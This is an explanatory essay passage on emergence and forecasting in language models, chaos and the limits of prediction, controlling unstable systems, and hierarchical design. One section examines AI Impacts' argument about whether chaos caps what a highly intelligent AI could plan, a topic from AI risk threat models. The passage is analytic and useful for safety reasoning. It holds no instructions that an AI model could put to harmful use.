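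Krakauer and colleagues want evidence of such a coarser level before anyone uses the word "emergent". Researchers must at least identify a small number of internal variables that explain or predict the model's behaviour without reference to individual weights, just as pressure helps explain or predict a liquid's behaviour without reference to its molecules. A jump in performance is not enough, because a program that lacks its last loop may fail completely and then work as soon as a programmer adds it, and nobody would call that emergent.

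They also distinguish language models from liquids by the source of their order. The order in liquid water comes from interactions between molecules that follow simple rules. A language model takes in an enormous amount of structured knowledge from text, and training adjusts each weight individually. Training may therefore have in effect programmed an ability into the model, with no simpler internal organisation behind it. One of their better candidates for emergence is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. They find the evidence incomplete even there, because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to predict moves.

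The definitions have almost opposite implications for prediction. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if extrapolating from small models fails to predict it. For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence gives people a simpler description of a system, which makes it easier to predict and control. Havlík's definition doesn't settle whether an ability can be predicted, because a forecaster can extrapolate from smaller models without deriving anything from the neurons. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether people can foresee a model's abilities.

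### Forecasts from smaller models

Researchers can predict a model's average loss much better than its abilities. In the simple form that Schaeffer and colleagues use, the loss of a model with N weights is

loss = (N/c)^α,

where c and α are constants and α is negative. Each tenfold increase in size then multiplies the loss by the same factor. Wei and colleagues note that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast the final loss of GPT-4 shortly after training began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

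Forecasting a model's loss is not enough to predict what the model will be able to do. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical losses can differ substantially on particular tasks, and that only a minority of the formulas for predicting task scores extrapolate reliably. Further training after the main run adds to the uncertainty. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), this training often brings out latent abilities, so models trained with similar compute can perform very differently.

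Scores on hard benchmarks are difficult to forecast because small models score near zero, which leaves no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get round this by giving the models help, for instance the first part of a worked solution. With enough help, many small models begin to score. In its simplest form, their law is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₁C + β₂H + β₃.

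Here C is the logarithm of the model's compute or size, H is the amount of help, and the βs are fitted constants. Help and scale enter the law in the same way, so a small model with hints provides information about a large model without them. The researchers fit the law to small models at every level of help, then set H to zero and C to the large model's value.

One test of the method used Delphi, a series of models trained in the same way at different scales, and a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Using only models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's compute, the method forecast the largest model's score of 25.9 per cent to within 3 percentage points. A standard formula fitted to the same models missed by 13 points. Across five families of models and three benchmarks, the method's median error was 4.3 points, against 21 for the standard formula. In one case the standard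 formula predicted almost 100 per cent for a model that scored 12 per cent.

These forecasts predict benchmark scores for large models that already existed. The method needs problems with known solutions, and it is sensitive to random variation between training runs. In the Delphi test, the average error was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged several runs at most scales, and 10.2 when they used the original single runs. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a smaller average error, 1.99 per cent over 66 tasks, but its forecasts use scores observed during training, so researchers can't make them before training starts.

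Forecasts of when a particular ability will appear cover a shorter range. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict whether larger models could do it without that training. In some cases the predictions held for models with up to four times as much compute. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when a simple copying ability would appear during a training run, though only in tiny networks. In 30 networks that differed only in their random starting values, a head that attends to the previous token formed about 975 steps (roughly 15 per cent of the run) before the ability appeared. Howe then fixed a 300-step forecast window and tested it on 20 new networks in two altered settings. The ability appeared within the window in 19 of them.

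The warning sign failed when Howe designed an artificial language in which the same head was useful for another purpose. The head formed in all ten networks that Howe had prevented from acquiring the ability. A rule that also required early signs of copying gave no false alarms, but a forecaster has to know a good deal about how the ability works to find such a rule.

All these methods start with an ability that someone has already thought of and can test. Wei and colleagues wrote that people probably do not know all the tasks a language model can perform when prompted. A developer who forecasts every benchmark score correctly may still release a model with a dangerous ability that no benchmark measures.

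## Non-linearity: when small changes have large effects

Extending a trend, as forecasters do with language models, is easiest when effects are proportional to causes. Stein and Raidl give the usual definition of a linear function. A function f is linear if, for any inputs x and y and any constant c,

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(cx) = c f(x).

A system is linear if it meets two conditions, additivity and proportionality, and non-linear if either fails. A spring under light loads meets both. If one weight stretches it by 2 centimetres and another by 3, the two together stretch it by 5, and doubling the load doubles the stretch. An engineer can therefore study each cause separately and add up the results.

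Many non-linear systems are easy to predict. A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so a car that needs 14 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour needs about 56 metres from 100. A pendulum's equation is also non-linear, because it contains sin θ, yet pendulums are regular enough to run clocks. A non-linear effect can also be smaller than a proportional one, as when a second bag of fertiliser adds less to the harvest than the first. The worrying cases are those where a small cause has a very large effect. Thresholds, triggers, feedback and chaos can all produce such effects, but some of them hinder prediction more than others.

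### Thresholds, triggers and feedback

Abbott's *What Makes Complex Systems Complex?* (2018) illustrates a threshold with a simple simulation of a forest fire that starts at one edge and spreads between neighbouring trees. If trees cover 59 per cent of the ground, the fire soon dies out, but at 60 per cent it spreads to most of the forest. Below the threshold the trees mostly stand in separate clumps, and above it one connected clump reaches across the forest. Someone who knows the threshold can predict the outcome when tree cover is well above or below it. Prediction is harder when nobody knows where the threshold is. Abbott cites the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf, who warned in 2018 that researchers did not know how close the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north were to a tipping point.

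A small trigger can also release a large store of energy, as when a spark burns down a house or a finger on a switch lights a stadium. The energy comes from the fuel or the power station, not the trigger. Abbott regards such stores as the general source of disproportionate effects. They don't make a system mysterious, since a light switch is very predictable and a computer consists largely of transistors that act as switches. Stores become harder to manage when one can set off the next, as in an explosion.

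Feedback is a loop in which a part's output returns to influence that part. It can steady a system, as a thermostat does, or make it fluctuate. In a classic model of predators and prey, more prey means more predators, which reduce the prey, and the two populations rise and fall in a regular cycle. Stein and Raidl point out that feedback often makes it impossible to solve the equations for all the parts of a system, such as the individual animals, although ecologists can still describe the two populations mathematically.

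Feedback can also make a change hard to reverse. Hunters and officials eliminated the wolves of Yellowstone National Park in the early twentieth century. The elk multiplied and ate the willows, and beavers, which depend on willows, abandoned the smaller streams. Without beaver dams, the water table fell and new willows could not take root. Abbott reports that after 31 wolves were reintroduced in 1995 and 1996, the elk declined from about 19,000 to 5,000, but the willows and beavers did not fully recover. Ecologists can explain this incomplete recovery by the feedback between beavers, water and willows.

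### Chaos in a one-line equation

Chaos is bounded, deterministic behaviour with sensitive dependence, meaning that small differences in the starting state grow into large ones. "Deterministic" means that exactly the same start always leads to the same result. Sensitive dependence alone is not enough for chaos. In Stein and Raidl's example, a tiny displacement decides which side of a roof a ball on the ridge rolls down, but its path after that is simple.

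Differences can grow in a linear system too. At 5 per cent interest, a one-pound gap between two savings accounts grows to more than 130 pounds after a century. But a 1 per cent error in the deposit is still a 1 per cent error in the final balance. A chaotic system stays within fixed bounds, so a growing error eventually becomes as large as the quantity the forecaster wants to predict.

The standard small example is the logistic map, which the biologist Robert May popularised in 1976 as a model of an animal population:

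x′ = r x (1 − x).

Here x is the size of the population in one generation, as a fraction of the largest possible size, and x′ is its size in the next. The constant r is the growth rate, and the factor (1 − x) represents crowding. The table shows two populations with r = 4.

| Generation | Start at 0.51 | Start at 0.52 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5100 | 0.5200 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.9996 | 0.9984 | 0.0012 |
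| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.0064 | 0.0048 |
| 4 | 0.0254 | 0.0990 | 0.0736 |
| 6 | 0.3567 | 0.9180 | 0.5613 |
| 8 | 0.3016 | 0.8419 | 0.5402 |
| 10 | 0.5305 | 0.9958 | 0.4653 |

The difference shrinks to about an eighth in the first step and then quadruples in the second. At each step, a small error in x changes by a factor of |4 − 8x|, the steepness of the map at that point. Errors therefore shrink when x is near 0.5 and grow almost fourfold when x is near 0 or 1.

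The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average of the natural logarithm of this factor over a long run. If λ is positive, a small error grows on average in proportion to e^(λt) after t steps. For r = 4, one can find λ by writing x as sin²θ. Then

4 sin²θ (1 − sin²θ) = (2 sin θ cos θ)² = sin²(2θ),

so each step doubles the angle θ and any error in it. Errors in x therefore also double on average, which means that λ = ln 2, or about 0.69.

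This gives the prediction horizon, the time until an initial error grows to the largest error that the forecaster will tolerate:

horizon = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error).

Suppose a forecaster starts with an error of one in a million and tolerates an error as large as the whole range from 0 to 1. Her horizon is ln(1,000,000)/0.69, or about 20 steps. Measuring the start a thousand times more accurately would add only ten steps. To forecast 100 steps ahead, she would have to know the start to about 30 decimal places. The formula is approximate because λ is the average growth rate of extremely small errors over a very long time. Stein and Raidl warn that a real error can grow much faster than this average for a while.

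### What remains knowable

It is possible to understand this population well without being able to predict its size after 50 generations. Someone who knows the equation can explain why long forecasts fail. Each step stretches the range from 0 to 1 to twice its length, which separates neighbouring values, then folds it back on itself, which keeps them within bounds.

She even has a formula for any future generation. If θ₀ is the starting angle, the population after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ₀). She doesn't have to simulate the map step by step, as she would with a computationally irreducible system. But to use the formula for the millionth generation, she would need to know the starting angle to about 301,000 decimal places. Chaos and irreducibility are different obstacles, and a system can have one without the other.

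The long-run distribution is also known. From almost any starting value, the doubled angles spread out evenly, and the population spends a fraction (2/π) arcsin √a of its time below any value a. It is below 0.1 in about 20 per cent of generations, above 0.9 in another 20 per cent, and between 0.4 and 0.6 in only 13 per cent. Exceptions include a population that starts at exactly 0.75 and stays there.

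She can also work out the effects of changing the growth rate, r. If r is 2, the population settles at 0.5 from any start between 0 and 1. If r is 3.2, it almost always ends up alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80. Chaos first appears when r is about 3.57, and some ranges of r above that still produce regular cycles. The equation is non-linear for all these values of r, but chaotic for only some of them. Knowing this, she can anticipate whether the population will settle, cycle or vary chaotically, which is a large part of pragmatic understanding. Engineers have also used sensitive dependence to steer chaotic systems with small pushes.

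### Patterns and particular events

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar distinction in a 1964 essay on complex phenomena. He held that scientists who study them can often predict the general pattern of events but not the particular events. One of his examples was the theory of evolution, which does not predict which species will appear but does rule out many outcomes. Biologists would have to give it up if horses began to bear winged foals.

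In a 2006 experiment by the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, about 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers assigned many of the visitors to eight separate groups, where each person could see how often earlier members of the group had downloaded each song. In all eight groups, the gap between hits and flops was wider than among visitors who chose without this information. But the hits differed between groups, and one song came first in one group and 40th in another. Early downloads attracted more downloads, so a few early choices could have large effects. A researcher who understood this feedback could have predicted the wider gap, but not which song would win.

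Hayek argued that central planners could never gather the knowledge they would need to run an economy. In *The AI Calculation Debate*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) says he thinks AI faces much the same problem. He says that no AI could predict a coin flip, or could have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide star. He attributes this to a lack of adequate data, not randomness. The coin example supports this explanation, since researchers have built a machine that tosses a coin so precisely that it always lands the same way up.

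According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, Sunstein also draws on Hayek's stronger claim about the "actual impossibility" of understanding why events in a sufficiently complex system happened or predicting what will happen next. Sunstein's main evidence is a challenge in which 160 teams used machine learning to predict how the lives of families with unmarried parents would turn out. They had years of data, but their models reportedly did only slightly better than chance. Failing to predict these outcomes doesn't show that nobody could explain afterwards why a particular family lost its home. It also doesn't show that non-linearity was responsible, because the records may have left out important factors.

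Sunstein concedes that AI might give accurate probability ranges even for complex systems, although he expects some ranges to remain too wide to be useful. In a talk reported in Harvard Law School's *What AI’s good at and what it’s not*, he cited researchers who compared romantic attraction to an earthquake, with "chaos-like processes" behind it. But he also cited a study in which only 10 per cent of judges did better than an algorithm. People's behaviour is complex in both cases, so complexity alone does not determine how well anyone can predict it.

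Hayek's distinction accepts theories that predict only patterns, and such theories are harder to refute. *Hayek’s The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, a commentary on his essay, describes a tension between insight into complex phenomena and a narrow version of Karl Popper's view that scientific theories must be open to refutation. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* finds that Hayek's method implies a second problem, which is that a model of a complex phenomenon may leave out so much that even complete data would not yield a full explanation.

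### Confirming a chaotic model

The logistic map is easy to understand partly because its equation is given. Scientists who study a natural system have to find out whether their equation is right, and sensitive dependence makes this difficult. Stein and Raidl set out this objection, drawing on the philosophers Jeffrey Koperski and Robert Bishop. Scientists often confirm a model piece by piece. They measure the starting state more accurately, or make the model more realistic, and check whether its predictions improve. With a chaotic system, better data may make the predictions worse even if the model is perfect.

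Suppose a population exactly follows the logistic map with r = 4, starting at 0.52 and reaching 0.996 after ten generations. A biologist who measures the starting value as 0.51 will predict 0.530 for the tenth generation. A colleague whose measurement is ten times as accurate, 0.519, will predict 0.329, which is further from the truth. Someone who judged the model by these two forecasts alone might reject it, even though it is exactly right.

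The biologists can avoid this mistake by testing the model over shorter periods. In each of the first eight generations, the measurement of 0.519 gives a better prediction than 0.51. They can also start again from fresh measurements when the error grows large, and compare the long-run distribution with counts from many generations. Comparing distributions is a weak test by itself, because a random-number generator that drew from the same distribution would pass without representing breeding or crowding. Stein and Raidl add that scientists who rely on statistics often cannot meet the assumptions behind their methods, and sometimes misinterpret the results.

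They conclude that scientists could never know they had the correct equation, because no one can measure the starting state with infinite precision. This is true if knowledge requires certainty, but short-range tests can still rule out many wrong equations. The problem is more serious when the starting state and the model are both uncertain and changing either can improve the forecast.

### The limits of weather forecasting

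In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather using numbers from a printout. The printout rounded them to three decimal places, so 0.506127 appeared as 0.506. The new run gradually diverged from the old one until the two had nothing in common. Two years later Lorenz published a model of convection with only three variables that shows the same sensitivity to small differences in starting values.

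Many people believe that nobody can forecast the weather in detail more than about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this limit to Jule Charney and colleagues, who reported in 1966 that errors in an early model of the global atmosphere doubled in five days, and extrapolated from there. If errors always doubled at that rate, meteorologists could keep extending their forecasts, because each halving of the initial error would add five days.

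Lorenz argued in 1969 that better measurement could not extend forecasts indefinitely, because errors grow faster in small eddies than in large weather systems. If an error takes seven days to spread from medium-sized storms to the largest weather systems, and each step at a smaller scale takes half as long as the one above it, the total cannot exceed 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days, however small the eddy in which the error begins. Lorenz later accepted that his 1969 model left out processes that matter for the atmosphere's actual limit. Newer simulations suggest a limit of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

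In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) call this accelerating growth of ever smaller errors the "real" butterfly effect, and distinguish it from ordinary chaos. They found that neural networks that forecast the weather are chaotic but usually lack the real butterfly effect. An earlier estimate had put the data needed for such forecasting at 10³⁰ years, but these networks learn from about 40 years of past weather, and some now forecast better than the best physics-based models on many common measures.

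Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both the accuracy and the missing effect to coarse-graining, since the training data leave out small and fast processes. They tested this on another model by Lorenz, with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. In networks trained on complete data, errors grew rapidly, as they do in the real equations, but these networks forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than networks trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals. The slow variables' Lyapunov exponent was about eight times smaller in the coarse version, which would make the horizon about eight times longer according to the horizon formula.

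They found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, a forecasting system made up of four networks with different time steps. The network with a 24-hour step gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one with a one-hour step did so for only 2.0. This may be partly because the one-hour network has to run 24 times for each day, so its own mistakes have more chances to build up. But the coarse networks struggle with unprecedented extremes, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the missing physics is one reason.

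In their 2025 paper, Vonich and Hakim used another such network, GraphCast, to challenge the two-week limit. They took 732 starting states from 2020 and adjusted each one to bring GraphCast's forecast closer to the weather that actually followed. They used the same method that engineers use to train a network, but changed the input instead of the weights. The average error after ten days fell by 86 per cent. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days. Vonich and Hakim argued that the atmosphere must be at least this predictable at large scales. They needed to know the later weather to find these starting states, so forecasters cannot yet use the method to predict tomorrow's weather. When they gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at only 21 per cent, on the fourth day, so some of the adjustments had evidently compensated for faults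 in GraphCast.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then tried to separate the two kinds of error and ran into the confirmation problem. Adjusting only the starting state reduced GraphCast's error over ten days by 79 per cent, adjusting only the model reduced it by 76 per cent, and adjusting both reduced it by 80 per cent. They therefore could not tell from the improvement in the forecasts whether the starting state or the model had been wrong.

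Vonich and Hakim partly addressed this problem by repeating the experiment and accepting a change to the starting state only if it also improved the forecast of a second model, Pangu-Weather. On their own, the new starting states reduced GraphCast's error by 31 per cent, much less than before, and Pangu-Weather's by 21 per cent, up from 14. Agreement between the two models is some evidence that the corrections are real, although the models may share errors. When Vonich and Hakim allowed a separate correction to GraphCast for each day, they reduced its error by 87 per cent, but such flexible corrections may fit one stretch of past weather without capturing how the atmosphere works. They now say that this casts doubt on whether their 30-day result shows a longer limit to predictability.

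## Controlling and designing non-linear systems

Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict a system, and some writers conclude that it also limits how well anyone can control one. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, used a game of pinball to argue that, because of chaos, some skills have a ceiling that no player could exceed, however intelligent.

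### The pinball argument

Heninger's simplified board has three round disks of radius R in a triangle, with a gap of length L between them. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible. Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance d. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits a spot where the surface slopes slightly differently, by an angle of at least d/R, and the bounce doubles that angle. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the error has grown to at least

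new error = (2L/R) × d.

With R = 2 centimetres and L = 5 centimetres, the error grows fivefold at every bounce. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, more than the radius of a disk. Quantum mechanics prevents the starting error from being much smaller, because placing the ball more precisely makes its speed less certain. Heninger concludes that nobody can predict the ball's path beyond 12 bounces. Better equipment would help little, for the same reason as with the logistic map.

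This is a sound argument about prediction. To reach a conclusion about skill, Heninger also needs the premise that a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. His own description of professional pinball counts against that premise. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores many points and returns it to the flippers. They have to predict only one shot at a time, and they mostly keep the ball away from the chaotic parts of the board. Heninger takes this as a sign of the ceiling on skill, but the players are trying to score points, and they score well this way.

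A player who could act between bounces, instead of only launching the ball and watching, would also escape the limit of 12 bounces. A camera could measure the ball's path to within a tenth of a millimetre, and a magnet under the board could nudge the ball back on course after every bounce. The error at the next disk would be about half a millimetre, and the magnet would remove most of it before it could grow further. This correction is physically possible, although the rules of pinball forbid it, and it would work as well at the thousandth bounce as at the first.

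The argument also doesn't depend on what kind of mind makes the plans. If chaos in the world made long plans hopeless for a very intelligent machine, it would make them hopeless for people too. Yet people complete dams and vaccination campaigns that take decades, even though the weather is chaotic.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) makes the more moderate claim that extra intelligence soon stops helping where success depends on forecasting chaotic motion and nobody can intervene. It compares pinball with noughts and crosses, which most people learn to play perfectly as children, and with chess, in which computers have beaten the best humans since 1997. It grants that a machine could outdo people at pinball by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the board.

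### Holding a chaotic system in place

Engineers usually control unstable systems with feedback. A controller repeatedly measures the system, compares the measurement with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Someone balancing a broomstick on her palm does the same. She can keep the stick upright without knowing which way it would fall if she stopped moving, because she corrects each lean while it is small. In *The Feedback Amplifier*, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström says that feedback can stabilise an unstable system and make good systems from bad components.

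Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to control a chaotic system. Such a system typically has infinitely many unstable cycles, patterns it would repeat forever if nothing disturbed it, and it comes close to each of them from time to time. An engineer can choose a useful cycle, wait until the system is near it, and then keep it there with small changes.

*The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) demonstrates the method on the logistic map, the population model x′ = r x (1 − x), with r = 3.8. The arithmetic is easier with r = 4. A population of exactly 0.75 then stays the same, since 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. If the population is off by a small amount d, the next generation is off by about −2d, because the slope of the map there is 4 − 8 × 0.75 = −2. Without correction, the error doubles and changes sign every generation.

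Suppose a manager can adjust the growth rate slightly, perhaps through the food supply. Raising r by Δr adds about Δr × 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875 Δr, to the next generation. To cancel the error of −2d, she needs

0.1875 Δr = 2d, or Δr ≈ 10.7d.

If she can change r by at most 0.1, she can cancel any error smaller than 0.1/10.7, or about 0.009. The table shows a population that starts at 0.755, so d is 0.005.

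| Generation | Without control | With control | Change in r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7550 | 0.7550 | +0.0533 |
| 1 | 0.7399 | 0.7498 | −0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.7698 | 0.7500 | 0.0000 |
| 4 | 0.8255 | 0.7500 | 0.0000 |
| 7 | 0.0906 | 0.7500 | 0.0000 |

The manager treats a curved map as if it were straight, so her first correction leaves an error of about 9.3d². This error is tiny when d is small, and the next correction removes nearly all of it. She only has to forecast one generation ahead.

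The method can be slow because the manager must wait until the population comes within 0.009 of 0.75 before she can act. According to the map's long-run distribution, that happens in about one generation in 73, so from a random start she will wait about 73 generations on average. If she could change r by only 0.01, she would wait ten times as long. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) describes slow convergence as the trade-off for stabilising a non-linear system with small actions.

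Sensitive dependence can shorten the wait for a chaotic system to reach a chosen state. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) used small pushes to send a system there quickly. In the logistic map, the effect of a tiny push grows as fast as a forecasting error, so it can soon shift the population by as much as its whole range. A manager who knows the current population accurately enough can choose a push that brings it close to the target of 0.75.

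Random shocks cause more trouble. One shock larger than 0.009 pushes the population too far away for the manager to control, and she has to wait for it to return. Ott and colleagues simulated another chaotic equation, the Hénon map, and found that the system usually stayed near its target but occasionally burst away from it. These bursts were less frequent when the noise was weaker. *Noise-induced failures of chaos stabilization* examines such escapes in the logistic map.

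Ott and colleagues designed the method for experimenters who don't know the system's equation and have only a record of measurements. From that record, they can estimate how errors grow near the target and how a small adjustment affects the system. Boccaletti and colleagues report that experimenters have used this and related techniques on lasers, electronic circuits, chemical reactions and a rabbit's heart. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues still considered it an open question how to control chaos that is spread out in space, as in turbulence.

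Ott and colleagues thought designers might build chaos into a machine so that it could serve several purposes. Small changes can hold a chaotic system in any of a large number of cycles, but they barely affect a system that already follows a stable cycle.

Control of this kind requires frequent measurements, a model that is accurate near the target for one step ahead, and a means of acting on the system. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) accepts that an unpredictable system may be controllable, but says the controller must be able to supply an input of the same sort as the disturbances that chaos amplifies, and do so within the Lyapunov time, roughly the time in which a small error grows by a factor of e, or 2.7. Meteorologists have measurements and good short-range models of the atmosphere, but few ways to act on it apart from seeding clouds. Very fast systems are difficult to control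 because measuring and responding take time. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, gained time by calculating each correction one or more cycles in advance.

### How fast a controller has to be

The control engineer Gunter Stein (2003), in the lecture *Respect the Unstable*, calculated what happens when the controller is barely fast enough. He started with the broomstick. If all its weight is at the top, a small lean grows over time t in proportion to e^(pt). The growth rate p is √(g/L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the length of the stick, so shorter sticks fall faster.

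Feedback always involves a trade-off. Let s(ω) be the factor by which the controller multiplies the effect of a disturbance that oscillates at frequency ω. If s is below 1, the controller reduces the disturbance, and if s is above 1, it makes it worse. A law that goes back to the engineer Hendrik Bode fixes the total. For a system with one unstable motion of growth rate p,

∫₀^∞ ln s(ω) dω = πp.

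The total is positive, so the controller must amplify some disturbances, and the more unstable the system, the more it must amplify them. Stein compares the designer to a ditch-digger, who can move dirt but not get rid of it. The amplification also has to fit below some frequency Ω, above which the controller is too slow to respond reliably. Spreading it evenly over this range gives the smallest possible peak amplification, e^(πp/Ω). Stein puts Ω for a person at 10 to 15 radians per second, or about two swings a second, and the table uses 12.

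| Length of stick | Time for a lean to grow 2.7-fold | Least possible amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 0.32 seconds | 2.3 |
| 50 centimetres | 0.23 seconds | 3.2 |
| 30 centimetres | 0.17 seconds | 4.5 |
| 10 centimetres | 0.10 seconds | 13 |

This is why most people can balance a broom but not a pencil. The same equation describes how both fall, but a person who knows it perfectly will still drop the pencil.

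Some aircraft are also unstable. If the lift on an aircraft acts ahead of its centre of gravity, a slight upward tilt of the nose increases the lift and tilts the nose further. Designers sometimes accept this because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down, which wastes lift. The X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, was so unstable at some speeds that flying it by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick. Its computers read the sensors and adjusted the control surfaces 80 times a second, and it flew successfully for several years.

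The X-29 had little margin, however. Its airframe began to bend at about 40 radians per second, which limited the usable range, and the instability grew at a rate of 6 per second. Stein recommends a ratio of at least ten between these figures, but the X-29's was less than seven. He calculated that even the best controller would amplify some disturbances by a factor of about 1.75. This was too much for the normal military safety margins, so the aircraft flew only under a special exemption. Several design teams recognised the problem only late in the project because their sophisticated software had hidden it. A short calculation, with hardly any detail about the airflow, shows that no controller could have done better.

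Another constraint is that a controller with limited speed or force can stabilise an unstable system only near its target. Past a certain point the deviation grows faster than the controller can reduce it, as when a broom balanced on a hand leans too far to recover. The Swedish Gripen fighter's instability grew about half as fast as the X-29's, but a prototype still crashed while landing in February 1989. According to the press reports Stein had seen, the computers worked properly, but the control surfaces could not move fast enough to keep up with the commands.

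### Dividing a system into parts

An aircraft's designers can concentrate on a few unstable motions, but a power grid or a large program has thousands of parts that can go wrong, too many for anyone to attend to at once. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon explained how the arrangement of the parts can make such a system manageable.

Herbert Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Customers keep telephoning, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever its maker puts it down to answer. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, which takes 111 assemblies. If each man has a one in a hundred chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part, Hora completes 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, of the assemblies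 he starts, and Tempus completes 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million.

Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch, but an exact calculation gives about 2,000. On average, Tempus adds a part 2.3 million times to finish a watch, and Hora about 1,170 times. Working without rest at one part a minute, Hora would take less than a day and Tempus more than four years.

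Simon gives a similar example about finding a solution. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief who tries combinations blindly needs 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, he needs about 500. Engineers gain in the same way when they can test each part of a machine before assembling it.

Units like Hora's also make a system easier to understand if they affect one another only weakly. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided by thin partitions into cubicles. A few hours after someone heats the cubicles unevenly, each room has a uniform temperature, but the rooms still differ. From then on, one thermometer per room is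 enough to describe how the building's temperature evens out over the following days. This coarse-graining works because heat moves quickly within a room and slowly between rooms.

Simon thought that most complex systems in nature are hierarchical because systems with stable intermediate forms evolve much faster. But people may also notice hierarchical systems more easily. According to a reader's notes on *The Architecture of Complexity by Simon, H. A. (1962)*, he admitted that important complex systems without a hierarchy might largely escape our observation and understanding.

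### Power grids and large programs

Power grids depend on both feedback and division into parts. All the generators in a grid run in step. When demand exceeds supply, they slow down, and governors automatically let in more steam or water. If the frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect some customers to keep the power on for the rest. Operators forecast total demand without having to know when any particular household will switch on a kettle.

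On 14 August 2003 an alarm program at an Ohio utility failed, so operators did not realise that power lines were sagging into trees and shutting down. The current from each lost line moved to other lines and overloaded them. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Quebec largely escaped because its grid exchanges power with its neighbours over direct-current links, which carry only the amount operators set.

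Simon's result about heat applies to linear equations, in which a weak connection stays weak, so it does not cover such a cascade. In a grid, a line that normally makes little difference to a distant city can become vital after other lines have failed. Engineers who want a nearly decomposable grid must therefore keep the connections between its parts weak during a failure as well as in normal operation.

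Software engineers can build such barriers into a program, and some learned the idea from Simon. *Suggestions for classroom discussion* (Saltzer, 1996) is a set of questions on Simon's paper for an MIT course on computer systems. An operating system creates such barriers by giving each program its own area of memory, so a faulty program usually crashes without affecting the others. But security software often runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it has no such barrier. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The new file required 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the computers that had already crashed.

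The mistake was small and easy to explain afterwards. Sending the file to a few thousand machines first would have revealed it with little damage, and many software companies release updates this way. They use feedback to make up for what they cannot foresee, watching how a change behaves on a small scale and reversing it if something goes wrong.

### Whether accidents are normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them, because they are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack and few chances to stop the sequence. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a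 problem in one department rarely harms another, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple enough that its operators know what to expect. Perrow classed nuclear power stations as both complex and tightly coupled.

His main case was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and someone had left the valves of the backup system closed after maintenance. A relief valve on the reactor opened, as it should have, and then stuck. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. Each failure was minor, and the operators' actions made sense given what they could see.

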